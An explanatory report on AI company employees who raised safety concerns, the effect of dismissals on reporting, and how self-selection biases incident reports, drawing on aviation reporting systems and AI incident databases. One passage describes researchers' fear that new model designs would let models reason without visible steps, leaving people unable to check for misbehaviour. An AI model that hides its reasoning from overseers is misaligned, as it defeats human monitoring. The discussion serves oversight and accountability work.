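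The critics' request for published outcomes is easier to meet than their request for independence. A company could publish each year how many safety concerns it received and how many led to a change, without giving details or changing its internal channels. An engineer's decision whether to report depends heavily on how likely she thinks it is that the problem will be fixed. No AI company's policy gives her a way to estimate that, so she has to judge from what happened to colleagues who spoke up before her.

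## Cases of AI employees who raised safety concerns

The best-known AI employees to have raised safety concerns worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Most were researchers or executives whose concerns were broader than a single shortened test, but their experiences are the precedents available to an engineer at either company who is deciding whether to report.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter

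Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He told Fortune (2024) there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

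Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that a former OpenAI employee risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Had he signed, outsiders could not have told him apart from a former employee with no complaints.

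In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The signatories mainly wanted safer ways to report concerns. They asked companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let workers raise concerns anonymously, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported.

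Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. According to the letter, broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, which would partly explain the lack of detail. An employee who obeys such an agreement can say she is worried but has to leave out the facts that would let anyone check whether she is right.

### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026

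In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

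The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation, since a company can have a genuine complaint about someone who has also objected to its plans. It would help to know whether the discrimination complaint came before her objections, and how OpenAI had treated executives who faced similar accusations but had not opposed a launch.

This executive's job presumably included questioning launches, so her objections may not have been voluntary in the way an engineer's would be. If her dismissal was retaliation, her seniority and official safety role did not protect her. Colleagues who knew only that she had objected and was then dismissed might conclude that it was retaliation even if it wasn't.

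### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Coxon expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, but he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, he told Mills (2026) in the interview *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach, so his concern would not have fit a reporting form that required details of what happened and when. He also rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times.

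Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon first told his bosses at Anthropic about his concerns and considered a safety role there. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) says he actually moved into safety research a week before resigning. He said that even that work felt like being complicit in the race. He also met Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was the right decision.

Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their stock vests, and Coxon left after four. Giving up the stock made him more believable because, as he pointed out, he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear.

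Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported it. Coxon may have prompted the essay, but so might the Hugging Face attack and the months of staff pressure that followed. Executives can also endorse slowing down without changing any test or release.

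Publicity for the resignation may not have been entirely spontaneous. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that the news site Pirate Wires found that a communications firm associated with AI safety figures had helped arrange Coxon's media appearances. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties. The finding suggests that becoming well known can depend on professional help, though it does not bear on whether his warning was right. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later posted a similar warning, which did not draw a comparable response.

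### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, another reprint from the Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account of what they had done beforehand. They feared that new designs would let models reason without writing down their steps, leaving people unable to check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni shared an outside researcher's proposal to prevent this with a Slack channel of two dozen people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, then helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a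 senior executive. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, told colleagues that METR might not get enough access to investigate the attack properly.

On 1 September The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had written the first proposal and whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source, and the three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

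Each of them describes a different reason for the dismissal.

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised the contact with Greenblatt, and the shared proposal contained no company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

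OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It also said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, according to the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It added that Wang's access to the email was not itself a problem. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was.

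Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and each may be partly right. The researchers were concerned about the design of future models, which is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. They could hardly discuss it in detail with an outside expert without coming close to something OpenAI wanted to protect. Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it gave METR's staff access to its systems, and it excluded model architectures from what employees should share.

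A week after the dismissals, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for employees who work with outside organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but later in October OpenAI described a pilot in which researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

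### Collective and anonymous speech

Employees can lower the risk of speaking up by doing it together. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 staff of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support ways of slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders signed the request, and both companies welcomed the idea. Wang, who also signed, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at such companies.

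A company can't easily punish someone for signing the same letter as its chief scientist. But a letter with so many signatories has to be general, and this one could not have mentioned a test that stopped on day four. It may still have helped future reporters. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, wrote beside his signature that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. People who know their colleagues share a concern can expect more support when they raise it.

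The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to organise that support. The Irish Times reported that Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition two days after Coxon resigned and invited people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. One of its goals is to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. If the engineer with the shortened test belonged to such a group, she might find colleagues willing to confirm what the original plan had been.

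Part of employees' leverage comes from the threat of leaving. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. A group of valued researchers therefore has more power than one engineer, provided the company believes they might leave.

Joining a collective action that many colleagues already support is much safer than starting one. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) found that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition in 2026 against the company's use of data from their computers to train AI. A worker who was organising a union at Meta in London still asked for anonymity for fear of reprisals.

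Other employees have spoken individually to outsiders who publish their accounts. Palisade Research's filmed interviews let AI staff explain their views at length, but people on camera are easy to identify, so the format suits opinions better than confidential facts about a test. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources to describe internal debates over models that many employees thought too dangerous to release. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

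The journalist presumably knew who these sources were, though readers did not, so the sources relied on her to protect them, much as someone making a confidential report relies on its recipient. Some of the people who described the debates were outside the companies, so readers can't tell how many employees spoke or whether several of them described the same event.

### Did public speech replace internal reports?

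*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* (Isaac and Conger) reports that The New York Times saw the group chat in which a colleague wrote that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying. The message shows that some of his colleagues already shared his view, but not that they had hidden it from their managers. Altman and Amodei had also been warning publicly about the dangers of AI for years.

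The chat is also a poor guide to what most employees thought. Its members were probably friendlier to Coxon's view than the average employee, and anyone who disagreed with him had little reason to say so at the time. Private agreement about a general danger also differs from private knowledge of a specific hazard, since ten colleagues could all believe that AI might kill everyone without any of them having seen a test go wrong.

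Coxon's resignation made it easier for others to speak. Within days, safety researcher Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind publicly voiced similar worries without leaving their jobs. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist. This pattern looks more like the NHS model, in which colleagues can support the person who speaks first, than like Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma.

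Employees usually tried to raise their concerns internally before speaking publicly. Coxon had spoken to his bosses, and Balesni to a board member. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, had disagreed with the company's leaders for "quite some time" before he resigned in 2024 and criticised it publicly. A public statement can also lead to more internal reports, as well as replace them. After Coxon's posts, AI workers urged top executives to pause development.

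In these accounts, employees raised concerns internally mostly through conversations, Slack messages and a written proposal. These may never have entered the companies' case files, so a board that relied on those files might believe that nobody had been worried until the resignations began.

Coxon could speak without revealing secrets because his warning was general, but the important part of the engineer's report is a confidential fact about one test. Publishing it might break her contract, and without it she would sound like one more employee worried about AI. For her, a public statement is a poor substitute for a channel that can receive confidential details.

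### Who became visible

The six people at the centre of these cases differed a good deal in seniority and in what they risked.

| Person | Work | When they spoke publicly | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI governance | After resigning | Nearly $2 million in vested equity |
| The OpenAI executive | Product safety | After her dismissal, to deny the accusation | A senior job and her reputation |
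| Coxon | Pretraining | On resigning | Anthropic equity due to vest in two months |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | AI safety | Before and after their dismissal | Their jobs |

Five of the six worked on safety or governance. People in those roles see more hazards, care more about them and may feel that raising them is part of the job. Only Coxon built models for a living, and his former colleagues did not think of him as especially vocal about safety. Many other model builders may have noticed something worrying and never mentioned it in public.

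Safety researchers may also find another suitable job more easily. Benton moved from Anthropic to METR, and METR later hired Greenblatt. An engineer who specialises in speeding up training runs may not want to work at a safety non-profit, or may find that it pays much less. There is little public information about the savings, families or visas of the six, so it is unclear how much these mattered.

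The public record omits people whose concerns a manager quietly dealt with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 engineers each report a problem internally. The company fixes 80 of the problems, rejects 16 reports without punishing anyone, and punishes the other four engineers. If two of the punished engineers and two of the 16 whose reports were rejected go public, outsiders will hear of four cases, half of them involving retaliation, although the company retaliated against only 4 percent of those who reported.

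The bias can also make a company look better than it is. People who sign non-disparagement agreements may never describe what happened to them, and breaking one can be very expensive. A British member of parliament said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a book critical of the company, faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached an order Meta had obtained to stop her from disparaging it. Meta said she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

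The Future of Life Institute's assessments of AI companies, which include publicly reported cases, show how uneven the evidence is. In late 2025, the Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Those companies may treat employees who raise concerns well, or their employees may be afraid to contact journalists. The Institute also found no new cases at OpenAI since that summer, but less than a year later OpenAI had dismissed the executive and the three safety staff.

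The cases therefore show that certain things happen, such as employees trying internal routes first or giving up money to speak. They are not enough to estimate how often AI companies punish people for reporting, because nobody knows how many people reported, let alone how many stayed silent.

### How a dismissal could change colleagues' beliefs

A single publicised dismissal could discourage many reports. Suppose the engineer in the earlier worked example puts the chance of repair at 0.6, so that her force to report is +1.62. If news of a dismissal doubled her estimate of the chance of retaliation from 0.1 to 0.2, the force would fall to −1.08 and she would stay silent, even if her manager and her company's policy had not changed.

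The effect depends on what colleagues think the person did. OpenAI staff who believe the three lost their jobs for mishandling secrets may avoid Signal but keep reporting internally, while those who believe criticism was the real reason may stop reporting altogether. OpenAI's silence about the details may protect the privacy of those involved, but employees have to guess which conduct could get them fired, and cautious engineers will avoid more than the company meant to forbid.

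Earlier cases probably influence those guesses. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Someone who believes his account will find it easier to believe Korbak.

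A dismissal could also make some people more willing to speak, out of anger or because the publicity brings results. OpenAI endorsed all three of the letter's recommendations, which might make an engineer think a problem is more likely to be fixed if she reports it, even as the dismissal makes her more afraid. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He argues that only signals that involved a sacrifice or were otherwise credible could reassure staff that safety advocacy would not harm their careers.

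Korbak says former colleagues have told the three they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is the most direct evidence of a chilling effect, but it comes second-hand from someone in dispute with the company. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's current employees had not commented publicly on the dismissals, which might reflect fear, legal advice or a belief that the company was right. The unnamed sources who spoke to Axios in November don't settle whether there is a chilling effect either, because AI employees were already talking to journalists anonymously in September.

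Comparing reporting before and after 1 October would provide better evidence. OpenAI could count the safety concerns it received each month and the share that were anonymous, and compare the trend with Anthropic's. This comparison would be imperfect, since Anthropic's staff read the same news and a run of incidents at either company would also change the numbers. It would help if researchers looked only at incidents that computer logs had recorded independently, and checked what proportion of them staff had reported.

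Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Auditors working inside OpenAI could test this by recording how many employees approach them and how many decline to talk. AIWI could also repeat its mid-2026 survey to see whether fear has risen more at OpenAI than elsewhere.

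## How self-selection distorts a collection of reports

A company usually wants to know which hazards are most common and whether they are becoming rarer. It can learn this from counting safety reports only if staff are about equally likely to report each type of hazard and their willingness to report stays about the same over time. When a dismissal frightens staff or a new policy reassures them, the number of reports can change while the number of hazards stays the same.

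### From events to expected reports

A report depends on someone noticing an event, judging it reportable and then reporting it, so the number of reports a company should expect is:

Expected reports = events × P(noticed) × P(judged reportable) × P(reported)

Each probability applies only to the events that passed the previous step, so the last is the share of events judged reportable that somebody reports. Multiplying the three gives the reporting probability. The formula counts several reports of one event as one and does not account for reports that the recipient loses.

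As an invented example, suppose an AI company has 100 blameless test failures in a year, such as runs ruined by a server crash, and managers cut another 300 tests short. The next year, the company introduces strong protection for people who report, and managers cut only 200 tests short.

| | Blameless failures | Tests cut short, first year | Tests cut short, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 300 | 200 |
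| Noticed | 80 | 150 | 100 |
| Judged reportable | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Reported | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Reporting probability | 40% | 5% | 15% |

In the first year, blameless failures were a third as common as shortened tests but were reported more than twice as often. In the second year, reports of shortened tests doubled, although the number of shortened tests fell by a third. An executive who saw only the reports might conclude that the protection had made managers behave worse.

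The first comparison fails because engineers reported the two kinds of event at different rates. If they had reported only 5 percent of each, the company could have expected 5 reports of blameless failures and 15 of shortened tests, which is the correct ratio. A company with a low reporting rate can still learn which problem is more common if the rate is the same for both, though small numbers will make the comparison rough. Chance alone would usually put the number of shortened-test reports between 8 and 22.

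### Where the biases come from

Some groups report much more than others. In the mid-1990s, pilots submitted about 96 percent of the reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and air traffic controllers about 3 percent. ASRS acknowledged in 1996 that its database therefore held many more records of pilots' errors than of controllers' errors. At an AI company where safety researchers do most of the reporting, the record will probably contain many reports of faulty evaluations and few of mistakes in assembling training data, which safety researchers seldom see.

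The same people may report some types of event more readily than others. Computers at the FAA's control centres were very good at catching aircraft that strayed from their altitude or route and came too close to another aircraft. ASRS received disproportionately many reports of these events, mostly from pilots, who could expect the FAA to know about them already and could use the penalty waiver. If an AI company's software flagged every agent that reached the internet without permission but ignored unfinished tests, its engineers might report the unauthorised access far more often than the unfinished tests.

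Severity can push reporting up or down. The FAA lists an incident's perceived severity among the factors that influence whether people report it. *Sample Surveys*, a chapter in a National Academies review of aviation safety data, describes a similar pattern in crime statistics. Police figures and victim surveys give similar totals for some serious crimes, which victims usually report, but can differ widely for other crimes. However, fear of blame can also discourage people from reporting a serious event. Some systems also exclude the worst events by design. NASA keeps accident reports out of its database, so nobody could use it to work out what share of aviation mishaps end in a crash.

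Reporting habits also change over time. A New York Times investigation quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* found that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not determine whether flying had become less safe or people had reported more. Earlier, the number of separate incidents reported to ASRS rose by 52 percent between 1988 and 1989, then stayed between about 24,000 and 28,000 a year until 1994. A change in reporting or record-keeping is the likelier explanation for that rise, because flying is unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in a single year and then stopped getting worse.

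A stable record can also be misleading. ASRS noticed that the mix of incidents in 1994 was remarkably similar to the mix for 1988 to 1994 as a whole. Aviation's problems may not have changed much, but the mix would also have stayed similar if the same groups had kept reporting the same kinds of event and leaving out the same others.

Reporting rates also differ between organisations and places. ASRS's *Altitude Deviations* (2008), a set of 50 reports with a warning about how to use them, gives the example of near collisions that seem concentrated in one area only because pilots there are more supportive of the reporting system. The same could happen with AI companies. If one company has 100 hazards and its engineers report 40 percent of them, while another has 300 and its engineers report 5 percent, the first will have 40 reports and the second 15, so the safer company will appear to have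 the worse record. A regulator or newspaper that ranked companies by their number of reports would punish the company whose engineers spoke up, and its executives might then prefer fewer reports.

Self-selection can even make two unrelated things look related. Suppose that an AI company has 400 problems, 200 caused by managers and 200 by accidents, and that half of each group are serious and half are minor. Engineers readily report accidents of either kind, but they report a manager's decision only when the problem is serious enough to justify the risk. All the reported problems caused by managers will then be serious, compared with about half of the reported accidents.

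| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, minor | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Accident, serious | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Manager's decision, minor | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Manager's decision, serious | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Half of the accidents and half of the problems that managers caused were serious. In the reports, however, the serious share is 67 percent for accidents and 95 percent for problems that managers caused, so a researcher might conclude that managers' decisions are especially dangerous. The shares differ because engineers were twice as likely to report a serious accident as a minor one, but 20 times as likely to report a serious problem caused by a manager as a minor one. If seriousness had doubled the reporting rate in both groups, the shares would have matched.

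### What the reports can still establish

One reliable report is enough to prove that something can happen. For example, a single report can show that a manager at an AI company was able to stop a test on its fourth day and release the model anyway, even if readers don't know how many tests the company ran.

The number of reports can also set a minimum for how often a problem occurs. NASA's database contains 34,404 incidents between 1988 and 1994 in which an aircraft climbed or descended past its assigned altitude, or more than 13 a day. ASRS concluded that at least that many of these "overshoots" had occurred, and probably many more. It added that decision makers often need only such a minimum to establish that a problem exists and requires attention.

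The minimum holds only if each record describes a different, genuine event. Duplicates are common because both pilots and their controller may report the same incident. In 1994 ASRS received 32,272 reports about 26,413 separate incidents, so 18 percent of the reports described an incident that had already been reported. The figure of 34,404 counts incidents after ASRS merged the duplicates it found, but ASRS may have missed some. Two of the 50 reports in the 2008 set have identical one-line summaries about a corporate jet captain who missed an altitude limit at a particular airport, and a reader can't tell from the summaries alone whether they describe the same flight.

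Some reports will also be mistaken. ASRS analysts may not check an account with anyone except the person who gave it. If 5 percent of the overshoots were undetected duplicates or errors, the minimum would fall to about 32,700, which would hardly change anyone's view of the problem. Duplicates and errors matter more when there are few reports. An AI company with three anonymous reports of shortened tests should find out whether three engineers were describing the same test.

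The number of reports gives a minimum for how often a problem occurs, but not a maximum. According to ASRS, the several thousand altitude deviations that people report each year might be more than half of those that occur or only a small fraction. The company in the invented example would know that it had at least 40 blameless failures and at least 15 shortened tests, but it could not tell from those minimums which problem was more common.

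Individual accounts are often more useful than the totals. In one report from the 2008 set, the first officer of a Boeing 757 approaching Atlanta described how a controller unexpectedly told the crew to follow a different arrival route. When the crew entered the new route, the flight computer dropped several altitude limits without their noticing, and the aircraft descended too early towards the path of another plane that was taking off. The controller also filed a report, adding that such deviations were numerous at Atlanta and that the FAA was recording them as navigation "anomalies" instead of pilot deviations. A search of the FAA's records for pilot deviations might therefore have missed them.

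At least three other reports in the set describe altitude limits or points on the route disappearing from the computer after a runway change. Together, the reports show a fault in how crews and computers work together. An airline could act on it without knowing what share of all altitude deviations it causes. William Reynard, a former director of ASRS, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that reports that look trivial in isolation can help reveal an important underlying problem.

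The set also contains 21 reports about departures from Teterboro airport in New Jersey. Pilots there may have been unusually likely to report, so these reports do not show that Teterboro accounted for 42 percent of altitude deviations. But the crews missed the airport's low altitude limits for many different reasons, including a misread distance, a similar call sign and an autopilot that failed to engage, which is a good reason to review the departure procedure. The FAA similarly advises people to use the database to identify hazards but generally not to determine distributions or trends.

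### Weighting and selection models

If a company knows the probability that each kind of event is reported, it can correct each total by dividing the number of reports by that probability. In the first year of the example, 40 reports of blameless failures divided by 0.4 gives 100 failures, and 15 reports of shortened tests divided by 0.05 gives 300 shortened tests. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each report of a shortened test counts as 1/0.05, or 20, events and each report of a blameless failure counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5.

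The probabilities that events get reported are hard to find. One way is to take a random sample of tests, investigate each thoroughly, and see how many of the problems engineers had already reported. The result has to be most accurate where reporting is rarest. If the true probability for shortened tests were 3 percent instead of 5, the 15 reports would represent 500 events, and if it were 7 percent, they would represent 214. An error of two percentage points in either direction would change the estimate for blameless failures by only about five events.

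The company would also have to keep measuring the reporting rate. If it applied the first year's rate of 5 percent to the 30 reports it received in the second, it would estimate that managers had cut 600 tests short, three times the true number. Weighting also can't correct for events that nobody ever reports, because there are no reports to multiply.

Sometimes the company wants to know what kinds of problems go unreported, rather than how many. Selection models estimate both who enters a sample and the thing of interest at the same time. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known one in the 1970s. These models work best when something affects whether people report but not the hazards themselves.

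A company could change how often engineers report problems, without changing the problems they see, by sending a monthly reminder to half its teams, chosen at random. Suppose that engineers in the reminded teams report 30 percent of the problems they see and rate their seriousness at 6 out of 10 on average, while engineers in the other teams report 10 percent, with an average rating of 8. The two groups should have seen similar problems, because the teams were chosen at random. For every 100 problems, then, the reminder brought in 20 extra reports, with an average rating of (30 × 6 − 10 × 8) / 20 = 5. In this example, the problems that engineers report without prompting are more serious than the ones a reminder brings in.

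This calculation assumes that the reminder discouraged nobody and did not change how people rated problems. The company can estimate the 70 percent of problems that even the reminded teams left unreported only by assuming that the pattern continues, which could be badly wrong. Those problems might be trivial, or they might be so damaging to a manager that no reminder would persuade anyone to mention them. A selection model also needs information about people who did not report, which a collection of reports does not contain.

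### Logs and surveys

A simpler way to estimate how often people report events is to compare their reports with an independent record. Flight data can reveal errors that pilots never noticed, and an AI company can check its logs to see which test tasks ran. If the logs contain 300 shortened tests and engineers reported 15 of them, the reporting probability is 5 percent, and the company can now count these events without reports.

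But a log covers only what somebody set it up to record. The National Academies note that piston-engine and turboprop private aircraft usually lack the recorders that airliners carry, so flight data leave out much of general aviation. A log of completed tasks would likewise miss a manager who persuaded engineers to write an easier test. The company could assume that engineers report such cases as rarely as they report shortened tests, but it could not use the log to check. Monitoring can also affect reporting. According to SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, flight data monitoring is likely to affect how crews use NASA's system, since many monitoring programmes give pilots an incentive to explain an alert to the airline.

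Surveys can find events that no log records. The US government interviews a random sample of households (about 68,000 in 2005) about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported to the police. Because the households are chosen at random, statisticians can calculate how far the results are likely to be from the truth, which they cannot do for volunteered reports. Some people still refuse to answer, so some self-selection remains.

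*Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a NASA plan to interview a range of aviation workers and produce statistically reliable estimates of risks and trends. Researchers surveyed airline pilots, but the project effectively ended when NASA gave a pilots' union an online version of the questionnaire.

Some pilots gave implausible answers, claiming to have flown 400 to 600 hours in the 60 days they were asked to recall. Flying 600 hours would mean ten hours a day without a day off. The National Academies warned that a few such answers can completely distort the estimated rate of a rare event. If 20 engineers out of 1,000 correctly reported seeing one shortened test each, and another who had seen none typed 100 by mistake, the total would be 120 instead of 20.

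### Capture–recapture

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose that engineers report 40 shortened tests and an independent log contains 50, with 10 tests on both lists. Engineers reported 10 of the 50 logged tests, or 20 percent. If they also reported 20 percent of all shortened tests, their 40 reports imply a total of 200:

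Estimated events = (reports × logged events) / events in both = (40 × 50) / 10 = 200

The two lists contain 80 different tests, so the estimate implies that another 120 appear on neither. The estimate is imprecise because only 10 tests appear on both lists. A standard margin of error puts the total between about 110 and 270, and this range doesn't account for the possibility that the method's assumptions are false.

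The main assumption is that engineers are equally likely to report logged and unlogged tests. This may often be false. An automatic alert might prompt an engineer to write a report, or she might not bother because the computer already has the details. Suppose engineers are k times as likely to report a logged test as an unlogged one. They reported 20 percent of logged tests, so they must have reported 20/k percent of unlogged ones. Since they reported 30 unlogged tests, there must have been 150k unlogged tests and 50 + 150k tests in total.

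| How likely engineers are to report a logged test, compared with an unlogged one | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 125 |
| Equally likely | 200 |
| Twice as likely | 350 |
| Four times as likely | 650 |

The two lists are the same in every row, so we cannot use them to tell which row is correct. A third source, such as interviews with randomly chosen engineers, would let statisticians estimate some of the dependence between the lists, though they would still have to make assumptions about the events missing from all three. The usual risk is that the estimate will be too low, because obvious events are likely to appear on every list and obscure ones on none.

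The method also requires accurate matching. If an anonymous form left out the model's name and the date, and the company recognised only five of the ten matches, it would estimate 400 events instead of 200. Removing identifying details protects reporters but makes missed matches more likely. A company could reduce the problem if whoever receives confidential reports compared them with the log before removing the details.

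Sari and colleagues found 324 incidents at an English hospital, with 303 in patients' records, 54 in staff reports and 33 in both. The formula gives a total of about 496, which would mean that staff reported about 11 percent of incidents. If staff were more likely to report incidents that also appeared in the records, the true share would be lower.

### How AI incident databases gather their entries

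The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined its procedures in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* and submitted an incident themselves. Anyone can submit an incident, reviewers check it before publication, and submitters get no reward. The database contained 657 incidents in May 2024.

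Although anyone can contribute, few people do. Four named individuals submitted about half of the incidents, and one submitted 149. If that person had changed jobs or become more interested in deepfakes than in self-driving cars, the database's apparent trends might have been different.

Most submissions have already appeared in the press. The Guardian was the most frequent source, with 143 articles, followed by The Verge, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Wired. An event therefore has to pass through more steps to enter this collection than to enter a company's own reports. It has to become known outside the company, a journalist has to find it interesting enough to cover, someone has to submit the article, and a reviewer has to accept it. If an event had a 50 percent chance of passing each step, one in 16 would be included.

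The press is more likely to cover an unusual failure at a famous company than a routine one at an obscure supplier, and it may not cover the hundredth failure of a particular kind at all. AI systems from Tesla, Facebook and Google appeared most often in the database. These companies may have had more incidents because they have so many users, but they also get more attention from journalists.

Agarwal and Nene found similar patterns in the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. It classified 47 percent of its 905 entries as American and 21 percent as concerning media, entertainment, sport or the arts. Agarwal and Nene argue that both databases under-represent critical infrastructure such as telecommunications and electricity, though they accept that incidents there may be less frequent. The databases alone do not show how much of the gap is due to under-reporting and how much to fewer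 incidents.

Comparing the two collections by capture–recapture would still give too low a total. They draw on much of the same news coverage, and AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's entries, so an incident in one is much more likely to be in the other than the method assumes. The method would also miss anything that never became public. The shortened test would probably appear in neither collection, because it was not a harm or a near miss and only people inside the company knew about it.

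### What 874 incidents can support

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 people who build software on existing AI models and surveyed another 86. They identified eight safety concerns from the interviews and sorted all 874 incidents then in the AI Incident Database by concern. An incident could count under several.

| Concern | Incidents | Share | Importance in the survey, out of 5 |
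|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 440 | 50.3% | 4.27 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% | 4.24 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% | 4.21 |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% | 4.35 |
| Data used to adapt a model | 66 | 7.6% | 4.56 |
| Storage and handling of data | 27 | 3.1% | 4.35 |
| Leaks of private data by a model | 18 | 2.1% | 4.55 |
| Data used to train the original model | 4 | 0.5% | 4.52 |

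Two of the researchers classified incidents independently and resolved their disagreements. After practising on 100 incidents, they reached an agreement score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that they applied the categories consistently, but consistent classification cannot correct for incidents missing from the database.

The study found hundreds of public allegations that an unreliable AI system caused or nearly caused harm. About 15 percent of the incidents involved both an unreliable model and irresponsible use, and a developer could read those cases to learn how the two problems occur together. But the study cannot show that half of all AI failures are due to unreliable models, or that problems with training data are rare.

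Gao and colleagues recognise the second limitation, explaining that data problems are reported less often because the database reflects what users see. If poor training data makes a model insult its users, the users will notice the insults and a newspaper will write about them, but only people inside the company could trace them to the data.

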